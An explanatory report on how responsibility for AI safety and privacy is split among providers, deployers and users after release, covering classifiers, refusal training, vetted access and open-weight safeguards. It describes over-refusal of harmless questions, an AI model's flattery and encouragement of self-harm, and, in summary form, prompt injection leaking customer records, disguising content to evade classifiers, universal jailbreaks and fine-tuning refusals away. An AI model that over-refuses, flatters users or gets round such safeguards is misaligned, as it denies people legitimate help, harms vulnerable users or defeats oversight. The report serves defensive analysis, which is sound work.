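# What AI providers owe for safety and privacy after release

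## The deployment chain and who controls what

AI tools reach most people through a chain of organisations. A developer trains a model, the software that turns a request into an answer. Other companies build the model into products, organisations such as schools and hospitals buy the products, and pupils, staff or patients type the requests. Before release, the developer can add safeguards, which are measures that prevent, limit or detect harmful use or harmful behaviour of the tool, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or adding a filter that checks answers before they reach the screen. After release, much depends on people the developer has never met, who choose settings, connect personal records and sometimes retrain the model.

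What AI companies owe for safety and privacy after release depends first on what they still control. A company cannot correct a model that runs on someone else's machines, and it cannot leak a conversation it never received. The provider is the company that develops a model or system and releases it under its own name. The deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, in its work or in a service to customers. The user gives the system its instructions. Statutes make finer distinctions between these roles, and some American ones use "developer" for the provider.

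### Five parties to one homework app

Suppose a small company sells a homework app to a school, whose pupils use it. The company pays for access to a general-purpose model instead of training its own. This model can do many kinds of tasks, and many products use it. It is hosted, meaning it runs on servers controlled by the provider or its cloud partner. The app sends requests to the model through an API, an interface between one company's software and another's.

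The model provider trained the model and can retrain it. It can also run classifiers on the traffic that reaches its servers. These are models that label a request or an answer as allowed or disallowed. The provider sees text arriving under the app company's account. It has little to distinguish a twelve-year-old's question from a teacher's unless the app company passes on a name or an age, or a pupil types one.

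The cloud host owns the machines and can shut a service off. It also holds data for the other parties, though contracts and encryption usually limit what its staff can see. It does not normally change how the model answers.

The app company has the most control over what pupils see. It writes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the pupil writes anything. It also decides which facts about a pupil to send with each request, keeps its own log of the exchanges, and adds its own filters. It can switch to a different model, but it cannot modify the provider's model.

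The school decides whether to use the app, which classes get accounts and which files to upload. It sees the dashboard the app company built but probably not the system prompt, and it may not learn that the provider has changed the model. The pupil sees a text box and can paste in anything, including news of a classmate's illness, but has no practical way to find out where the text went.

### Four forms of release

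The same model can reach the same pupil by other routes. If the pupil uses the provider's own chat app, the provider deals directly with the pupil or the school, and the homework company is not involved. With an API, the homework company operates between the provider and the pupil. On a third-party cloud, the homework company rents the model from a large cloud business that offers models from several providers, and the app's requests may never reach the provider's own servers. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and change its trained parameters, so the homework company could run a copy on its own machines and have no further dealings with the provider.

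| Form of release | Block a request | Read records | Update the model | Suspend a customer | Withdraw the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own app | Provider; school or parent where settings allow | Provider; account holder; school on some plans | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| API | Provider on its servers; app company in its software | Provider, for as long as it keeps them; app company | Provider; app company picks among versions on offer | Provider suspends the app company; app company suspends schools and pupils | Provider withdraws the model; app company withdraws the app |
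| Third-party cloud | Cloud host; app company | App company; cloud host within its contract; provider only if the terms allow | Provider supplies a new version; cloud host installs it | Cloud host, sometimes at the provider's request; app company for its own customers | Cloud host or provider ends the offer; app company withdraws the app |
| Open weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Anyone, for their own copy; provider can only publish a newer one | Whoever runs the copy; provider has only its licence to invoke | Provider can take down its download page; existing copies keep working |

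Contracts and product settings can change who controls what in particular cases, but control generally depends on who runs the servers. Safety and privacy often conflict over who that should be. A school that wants no outside company to hold its pupils' conversations does best to run an open-weight model on its own machines, but the provider then cannot detect or stop misuse.

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards organisation OASIS Open, maps duties onto a similar scale. The scale runs from finished applications such as ChatGPT, where the supplier manages nearly the whole system, through managed platforms such as AWS Bedrock, to bare infrastructure on which customers install a model themselves. The application's developer writes the system prompt in a finished application, while the customer writes it on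 a managed platform. On bare infrastructure, the framework gives the customer complete responsibility for the model's safety, but it also lists the model provider as accountable for built-in guardrails in all three arrangements. These two assignments are hard to reconcile for downloaded weights, because the customer can train the guardrails away without the provider knowing.

### Three senses of responsibility

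When people call a company responsible, they may mean more than that it has control. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three senses of responsibility. Capability is having the specialised skills and resources to address a risk. Obligation is the extent to which a party should take the lead. Causal influence concerns whose failure to act lets the harm happen, though survey respondents saw a broader wording that covered any party that "causes or contributes to" the harm.

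The ability to prevent a harm, the duty to prevent it, and the failure that allowed it can belong to different parties. Suppose a school uploads a class list with notes on learning difficulties to an app, and the app repeats one pupil's notes to another. The school could delete the file in a minute, and the app company could restrict which files the assistant searches. The provider could train the model to be more careful with personal details, but that would be slow and would change the model for every customer at once. Most people would say the app company should have acted, since it sold a product for children and knew how the search worked. But the school and the app company both let the leak happen, because it required the upload as well as the unrestricted search.

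Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about who is responsible for addressing AI risks. They used a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and sees the group's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and each expert rated only the risks they claimed expertise in. For each risk, they gave seven types of actor two scores from 1 to 5, one for how vulnerable the actor is and one for how responsible it is for addressing the risk.

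MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's companion website, defines the seven types. A deployer puts AI into products or services, for its own staff or for the public, so both the homework company and the school would count. The homework company might also count as a developer of specialised AI. The remaining types are the general-purpose developer, the infrastructure provider, the user, the governance actor (anyone who makes or enforces laws and standards) and the affected stakeholder, such as the classmate whose illness someone else typed into the box.

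On nearly all of the 24 risks, the panel gave general-purpose developers a median responsibility of 4 or 5, where 5 means "primarily responsible". Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored in the same range on most risks. The panel rated users moderately responsible at most, and gave affected stakeholders a 2 or 3 on most risks. Users and affected stakeholders scored higher on vulnerability, with medians of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk, while infrastructure providers mostly had a 2.

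The panel was unusually united in holding developers responsible for misuse. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as consensus only if at least 90% of answers fell within a point of the median, and they name malicious use among the areas where developers' high score most clearly met that test. Not every written comment put developers first, however. An expert on cyberattacks ranked deployers highest, because they hold the access keys, run the networks and respond to incidents, and rated general-purpose developers and infrastructure providers one step lower. On fraud, another expert kept governance actors at "minimally responsible" and compared them to judges, who must hold criminals to account but are not responsible for the crimes. That comparison reveals an ambiguity in the survey, which used one scale for two different duties, a company's duty to fix something and a regulator's duty to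 make the company fix it.

On privacy, where 106 panel members claimed expertise, the published comments lean towards holding the deployer responsible. One expert with experience on the deployer's side argued that the deployer picks the vendor and its data terms, decides how long logs are kept and who can open them, and is the only party with a continuing relationship to the people whose data are at stake. The same expert said the companies upstream know little about purpose or consent. Another expert rated users minimally responsible because they have learned to skip the terms and conditions and often have no alternative service. A pupil whose school chose the app fits that description. The researchers picked these excerpts partly for variety, so they are better evidence of the experts' reasons than of how many experts held each view.

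The headline finding reflects informed opinion about who should deal with AI risks. Of the panel members who gave an employer, 45% worked at universities and 4%, nine people, at frontier AI companies. Some members had nominated themselves. A more important limitation is that each expert gave a single score for responsibility as a whole. A 5 for general-purpose developers might mean that they are best able to act, that they have the strongest duty, or that their omissions do the most damage, and the scores don't show which the panel meant. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and they describe the disagreement over responsibility as largely normative, so more data would not settle it. The finding counts against the idea that a provider's part ends at release, but it doesn't show how to divide responsibility for a particular failure between a provider and a deployer who both made mistakes.

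### Dividing one failure by layers

CoSAI's framework offers one way to make that split. It divides an AI system into five layers: the business and its use of the tool, the information, the application, the platform and the model. It lists components within each layer, and each component should have "exactly one accountable party". "Accountable" is a term from project management, meaning that this party answers for the result, though others may do or support the work.

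CoSAI's worked example is a customer-service chatbot connected to a company database. An attacker gets it to expose customers' personal records through prompt injection, which means inserting instructions into the text a model reads so that the model follows them. CoSAI divides responsibility among four parties. The model provider is responsible for the base model's susceptibility to such instructions and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is responsible for keeping customers' systems separate, which limits how far the damage spreads. The application developer is responsible for checking inputs and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the records. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying its data, defining what the chatbot may reach and having a plan for when something goes wrong. This division is meant to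 end the usual pattern in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud company blames its customer and the application team blames the model's limits.

This works well where one control has plainly failed, but it is harder to apply when the harm required a mistake by each of two parties. Suppose the model follows planted instructions once in every fifty attempts, and the application developer has given the chatbot access to the whole customer table, although it only needs the record of the customer it is talking to. An attacker whose instructions are followed can then read the whole table. Narrower access would have limited the leak to one record at most, and a model that never followed planted instructions would have prevented any leak by this route.

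The rule is useful here because it assigns two repairs to two owners, neither of whom can wait for the other. It also allows duplicate protection, since the provider and the developer can each run a filter and answer for their own. But the leak arose from the combination of a model with a known weakness and an open database, and somebody had to notice that the two were together. CoSAI's "integration security" component, for which the application developer is accountable, could cover this. Assigning the combination to the developer preserves the rule but makes the developer answer for a danger it can only partly see. The provider is much better placed to measure how often the model obeys planted instructions. Unless the provider publishes a usable figure, the developer is accountable for a risk it cannot estimate.

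The experts in the Delphi study disagreed about the same point. One, writing about security flaws, thought it wrong to hold the model's developer responsible at all, because the weakness lies in the finished system and no system can be expected to secure itself. Another attributed prompt injection to the models' architecture, which processes prompts from administrators and users identically, and concluded that outside guardrails can reduce successful attacks but are unlikely to prevent them all. If the second expert is right, every developer who connects a model to personal records is relying on a component that will sometimes fail, and limiting the model's access to the data matters more than any filter.

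CoSAI does not always follow its own rule. Its list of the evidence each layer should produce names two accountable parties for three of the five layers. It also has the supplier of an agent platform share accountability with the application developer for software agents that act with little or no human approval. The layers with two accountable parties may still fit the rule, since each component within them can have a single owner. Shared accountability for agents is a real exception, because an agent's behaviour depends on the platform and the application in ways that are hard to separate. CoSAI also leaves the consequences of failure to regulation and contract, so a company can follow the framework exactly and still not know who compensates customers whose records are leaked.

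## Safeguards that run on the provider's servers

To stop harmful requests, the provider of a hosted model can check requests before the model reads them, train the model to decline, and check the answer while the model is writing it. Suppose a pupil using the homework app asks how a virus gets into a human cell. The question is ordinary school biology, but it shares vocabulary with questions that providers try hard to block.

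### From account check to answer

The request arrives with a key that identifies the app company's account. The provider checks that the account is not suspended and looks up which safeguards apply to it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a stricter setting for accounts the company considers higher risk, under which the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests. An account check doesn't catch people who have no record of misuse or who use a stolen account. It also treats the app company as one customer. OpenAI can act against one pupil without affecting the app's other users, but only if the app company sends an identifier for each end user.

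An input classifier labels each request before the model responds. It catches plainly worded dangerous requests but misses those that look harmless on their own, such as one step of a longer project, and those whose wording hides their purpose.

The next safeguard is the model itself, which developers train on examples to decline some requests and answer others in a safe form. It can take the whole conversation into account. OpenAI tested this layer alone, without its production filters, on a fixed set of prompts that attacking models had written to get around refusals. GPT-6 Astra withheld unsafe help on 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts, compared with 5.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favors Astra because the prompts were written to defeat older models. Astra still gave unsafe help on 8.5% of the cybersecurity prompts.

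Another weakness of refusal training is that the model must judge claims it cannot check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model released with different safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5.

An output classifier reads the answer as the model produces it and can stop the model midway. It catches harmful answers to innocent-looking requests, including those that refusal training failed to stop. If it reads only the answer, it misses harmful text whose meaning depends on the question.

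The pupil then receives the answer or a block, though providers also use milder outcomes. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI pauses an answer when the model's internal activity looks suspicious, runs a second check, and either resumes or blocks the answer. On most interfaces, when Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a request, Anthropic sends it to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A pupil whose virus question is flagged will probably still get a decent answer, and an attacker gets only what the older model can offer. The classifiers consistently flagged requests in Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so the company concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does. That conclusion holds only while the classifiers flag such requests, and the tests did not try to evade them.

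### Why most flags are wrong

A classifier gives each request a score, and the provider chooses the threshold above which the system acts. Suppose that 100 of every 100 million requests are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. It flags 95 dangerous requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. Although the classifier is good by most standards, dangerous requests are so rare that only about 0.2% of its flags are correct.

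The general formula needs three quantities. Let *p* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous requests that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. Then:

share of flags that are right = (*p* × *s*) / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

In the example, *p* is 0.000001, *s* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.0005, which gives about 0.0019. Catching every dangerous request would barely raise that figure, while halving the false-alarm rate would nearly double it.

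Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Suppose a lower threshold lets the classifier catch 99 of the 100 dangerous requests but raises the false alarm rate to 0.5%. The provider then stops four more dangerous requests and blocks about 450,000 more harmless ones, or more than 100,000 for each additional dangerous request stopped. That might be justified for a request that could help someone build a biological weapon, but it would be absurd for a rude poem, so providers have good reason to keep the strictest filters for a few subjects.

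Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how imprecise the setting can be. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June, asking Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, though the same question soon got a normal reply. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%. Anthropic continued to bar dual-use work, meaning work with both legitimate and harmful applications, in fields such as virology and toxicology. The 85% figure counts only blocks, so it doesn't show whether more dangerous requests now get through.

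SecureBio, an organisation that evaluates biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on, and OpenAI published the results. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also wrongly refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%. In OpenAI's own biology tests, which used different questions, the model alone scored 99.8% on the most severe requests. Part of the gap between this score and 82.9% may come from disagreement about what a model should refuse, which a better classifier would not resolve.

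Providers add a second stage to reduce false alarms. Suppose a slower, more accurate classifier rereads only the 50,095 flagged requests, catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. About 90 dangerous requests and 500 harmless ones remain flagged, so 15% of the final flags are right, but the provider misses five more dangerous requests. The second stage helps less if both classifiers make the same mistakes, such as flagging harmless requests because they contain the word "virus".

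A second stage also saves money, because the expensive classifier reads only the small part of the traffic that the first stage flags. The provider can still set the first stage to flag generously, since the second can correct its false alarms. OpenAI uses a fast classifier that checks only whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. When it does, a second model compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. The first stage would probably flag the pupil's virus question, and the second would then allow the answer.

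### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed measurements of one such system. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution" that defines harmful and permissible content, generated artificial training examples from it, and trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers as they stream out. When a new danger appears, the company can revise the constitution and generate new examples. The system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which would be 380,000 refusals in the example above.

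An attack on this design led to its successor. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that because each classifier judged only one half of the exchange, attackers could disguise or scatter harmful content so that neither half looked harmful. Such disguises also tend to make the model's answers worse. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The researchers found little reassurance in these drops, because the gap between them suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

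To fix this, they used a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. This worked better but took 50% more computation, so they added a first stage that needs much less, called a linear probe. A language model computes long lists of numbers as it writes, and the probe takes a weighted sum of them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. For one mid-sized model, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, or word fragment, compared with some 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The system uses a running average over recent tokens so that one alarming word does not trigger it. When the average crosses a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

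To compare designs, the researchers had testers look for attacks that worked across eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A bypass counted as serious if it drew answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Classifier cost (rebuilt 2025 design = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Real traffic refused |
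|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design: separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and hard to dispute. The final system ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025, without blocking any exchanges. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and roughly one in 110 of those exchanges would have ended in a refusal. The new architecture accounts for only part of the drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, because the rebuilt 2025 design, with its thresholds reset, already refused only 0.073%.

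The 1,736 hours of testing are weaker evidence of resistance to attack than they might seem. If the final system were no harder to break than the rebuilt 2025 one, equally skilled testers making 198,000 attempts would find three or four serious bypasses on average, but about one time in nine they would find one or none by chance. No tester got the system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. But experts outside the bounty programme found universal bypasses for the design in the third row, using automated tools and considerable effort.

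Cunningham and colleagues also replayed about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks. At a threshold that flags 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe alone let roughly 1.4% of the attacks succeed, and adding a small separate classifier reduced this further. The probe and the classifier made less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers did, which matters because a second stage helps only if its mistakes differ from the first's. Recorded attacks can't adapt to the new defence, so a determined attacker would probably succeed against the probe alone at least 1.4% of the time.

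### How long experts need

Some attack nearly always works, so a more useful measure is how long skilled people need to find it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested advanced models since November 2023, looks for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful requests. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI reported finding one in every system it tested. But for biological misuse, the expert time needed rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reported that the time rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

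The need for a few hours of expert work will deter a curious amateur, but a funded group can easily pay for that work. The measurement also covers only the time to the first success, after which an attacker can reuse the technique or share it. The companies did not all improve equally, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which announced the findings, noted that protection still varied among them.

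Hosting helps most after someone has found a bypass, because the provider can repair the safeguards for every customer at once. In summer 2026 the US government imposed export controls after a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. When the model returned on 1 July, a new classifier blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The company already knew about that technique, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would block a new one.

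The system cards of September 2026 suggest that safeguards have become harder to defeat since AISI's report, though they measure this differently. In one part of OpenAI's automated search for weaknesses, the model under attack alone used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, a widely used AI chip. OpenAI's searches found new bypasses that elicited help with developing exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws), and the company added countermeasures. Four outside firms, which could see which safeguard had blocked them, found no bypass that met OpenAI's severity criteria. Anthropic found no "critical severity" bypass of Fable 5.1 and called defeating its safeguards "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

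Anthropic grades a bypass by how much the attacker gains, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack and how easily others could find it. When it published the scheme as a draft, Anthropic acknowledged that the field had no agreed scale of severity. Each company therefore applies its own standard to its own product, and the results cannot be compared with each other or with AISI's hours. A customer choosing between the two models would learn more if one outside laboratory attacked both under the same rules.

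### Looser safeguards for vetted users

A hospital's security team testing its own network may type the same request as an attacker planning to break into it. No classifier can tell the two apart from the text alone, so providers have begun to check identities outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which launched the latest versions in November, described Fable as the version for all users. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes. OpenAI has comparable programmes, one for life-science organisations and one for defenders of computer systems.

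Verification greatly expands what a user can do. OpenAI tested Astra on building proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a security flaw is real. The model completed 2.4% of these tasks under ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the setting for verified defenders. Access stayed fairly narrow, since Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary hacking requests with Daybreak Blue on. OpenAI still monitors verified users and blocks the highest-risk kinds of help.

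The false-alarm formula helps explain why this is reasonable. If vetting works, dangerous requests are rarer among verified users, so an even larger share of flags would be wrong. A false alarm also does more harm when it interrupts vaccine research than when it spoils a homework answer. Both are reasons for a looser threshold. The danger is that vetting will approve the wrong people, who then face fewer barriers than anyone else. OpenAI lists stolen accounts and work outside an approved purpose among the risks, and requires individual members to turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak Blue.

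The provider should be the first party responsible for vetting, because it sets the criteria, decides each application and changes the safeguards. If it admits a fictitious laboratory, it has failed at a task that nobody else in the chain could perform. After admission, the organisation controls who uses the account and for what. Only the organisation is likely to notice that a researcher has drifted from the approved project, or has left for another job with the login still working. This division fits CoSAI's rule of one accountable party per component well, since the provider is accountable for admission and the organisation for supervising its staff. The provider still has to recheck organisations periodically, because an approved laboratory may later change hands.

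### Another company's cloud, and another company's model

When a cloud company sells a provider's model, the two companies may each control some of the safeguards. Refusal training is part of the model, so it applies wherever the model runs. A probe has to run on the same machines as the model, which belong to the cloud host, and separate classifiers work only if someone installs them there. The host may run the provider's classifiers, its own, or both, depending on their contract. The host also takes over the account check, because it signed up the customer. CoSAI makes the model provider responsible for built-in guardrails, which is fair for refusal training but harder to defend for a filter that only the host can switch on.

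Safeguards vary even among one provider's products, so a buyer cannot infer them from the model's name. OpenAI runs a separate monitor that checks whether Astra is acting outside its instructions, but not on its Chat Completions interface, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. The homework company should ask the cloud host which filters run on the company's requests and who reviews what they flag. The company may also want its own filters, which it may be able to adjust through the host's settings.

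These safeguards work only on the traffic that reaches them. OpenAI warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into something harmful. A provider that stores enough requests can connect some of these steps on its own servers and restrict or ban the account. It cannot see what the same person asked a competitor, or an open-weight model on a laptop. If someone splits a dangerous project among three companies, each company's classifier may correctly allow its part, and a stricter threshold would mostly block other people's harmless questions. To connect the parts, the companies would have to share information about the requests of customers, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong.

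## Safeguards in models whose weights are published

If the homework company downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, only the safeguards inside the model are sure to come with it. The provider can publish a filter alongside the weights, and a careful company will use it. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such filters as trivial for anyone who holds the model to disable. The provider has no account to suspend, and it cannot make anyone install a corrected version.

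A provider cannot take back a model after publishing its weights. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for users who have downloaded gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published that August. That model has had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models.

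The provider's remaining work passes to whoever runs the copy. Before connecting an AI agent to real data, organisations should know who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it, according to TechInformed's summary of guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A small homework company may have nobody to do these jobs.

The Decoder reports that AISI put open-weight models four to seven months behind hosted ones, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. AISI warned that these models' growing hacking ability creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A provider can reduce that risk only before it publishes the weights.

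### Refusal training and tamper resistance

Refusal training takes a publisher little extra work, because a hosted version of the model needs it too. It works in the model as downloaded and stops people who seek harmful help only by typing a question. But anyone with the weights and some skill can remove it by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A company can also weaken it by accident when fine-tuning the model on harmless material such as its own worksheets.

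Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals survive further training, but they usually test each under conditions they chose themselves. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared such defences under the same conditions. They subjected 21 open-weight models, five of which already had a published defence, to nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and attack, they searched for the most damaging settings, counting only results in which the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that rule, a model that complied with every request but had lost its knowledge would appear dangerous. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

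Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack, and undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Most of the models were small, but two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, reached 0.88 and 0.93 in preliminary tests.

The defences gave little protection, and some made the models much less accurate on knowledge questions. One lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model using it answered only about 18% of the knowledge questions correctly before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences. Two of these cut the knowledge scores of Llama models to between 7% and 9%, no better than guessing, and the attacks still worked. Against a much weaker attack, one carefully tuned defence reduced the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but it helped far less on another. Such training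 may therefore limit accidental damage, but none of it withstood a full-strength attack.

According to Hossain and colleagues, developers often report in papers that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, each of which is one adjustment of the model's parameters. Independent testers have found that the best defences last several hundred steps.

### Leaving dangerous material out

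Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. Data filtering is meant to keep the model from learning it during pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, when a model learns from an enormous collection of text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models had the same design and each learned from 550 billion tokens, but their training text differed.

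The filter worked in two stages, much like the classifiers on a provider's servers. The first stage searched for listed terms such as "pathogen" and passed the 92% of documents that contained fewer than two. A small classifier then checked the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed terms.

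The researchers measured the effect with public biology questions that serve as a harmless proxy for weapons knowledge. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no measurable loss of performance on unrelated subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text the filter had removed, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models resisted throughout, more than ten times as long as the best defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects.

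O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 training steps a large number, since anyone who can run a hundred can probably run more. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain. The harmless stand-in dataset cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous one would require rarer expertise. The protection therefore depends on how scarce the missing material is outside the model, and material as common as software manuals would be easy to put back.

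The filtered models also answered well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. A homework app that searches the web could supply such passages, though anyone able to find one could also read it without a model. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from answering well from supplied passages, but no combination of defences worked when passages were combined with fine-tuning. The experiment used small models that were weaker than others of their size, and tested them only on multiple-choice questions. It is good evidence that filtering beats the alternatives for specialised knowledge, but much weaker evidence about the largest models of 2026.

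Filtering has not worked for every kind of harm. Models trained on text without toxic material did not reliably resist attempts to make them toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because abuse, unlike virology, requires no precise facts. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing whole scientific domains is more durable than removing narrow topics. They treat hacking as an open question, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

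Running a filter adds little to the computing bill, but filtering has other drawbacks. A developer may discover that a filter is poor only after a long training run, and then have to start again. A broad filter also discards harmless documents, including some that would help the model explain viruses to a pupil.

### Worst-case tests of gpt-oss

A provider can also attack its own model before release to decide whether it is safe to publish, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an adversary with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods to remove the model's refusals and then to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Refusals fell to nearly zero, with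 little loss of general ability.

The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and trailed it on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points above DeepSeek R1, a leading open-weight model, when both could browse the web.

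Training on hacking exercises helped very little. The altered model still performed worse than o3 and, like the other models tested, completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge. That was reassuring in August 2025, but every developer was trying to fix those weaknesses.

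OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group then concluded that the altered model had not reached "High" in either field. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not give those other models the same hostile training, so their comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added. But they acknowledge that better tools or more specialised data might have improved gpt-oss's results.

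The study also found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability, even though OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss and not for o4-mini. If many documents repeat a fact, a model can still learn it from the half that remains. The comparison is therefore evidence against thinning out biology text, but it is little evidence about removing nearly all the relevant documents, so it need not contradict *Deep Ignorance*.

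Worst-case testing is expensive, and a small developer may lack the budget and expertise for it. It also does not protect the weights. It measures what skilled people could do with the tools available at the time of the test, but people can still use the published copies with newer tools later.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and rising general ability

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a direct test of filtering training data to limit hacking ability. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that hacking ability rose steadily as the company increased this further training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning stage, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.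 It removed both from the version it meant to publish and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

The company then compared versions on an internal test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the published version solved 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the original K3 scored 33.3%. K3 was already capable in cybersecurity. In a US government evaluation published by NIST, it scored 32% on a different test of exploit development and outperformed GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity as of June.

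Without the removals, the further training would have added 57 points to K3's score. The removals reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. They look somewhat more effective when measured by the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%, and a harder test might show a clearer difference between the two versions. Even so, the published model solves well over twice as many tasks as its predecessor, although Moonshot deliberately held it back.

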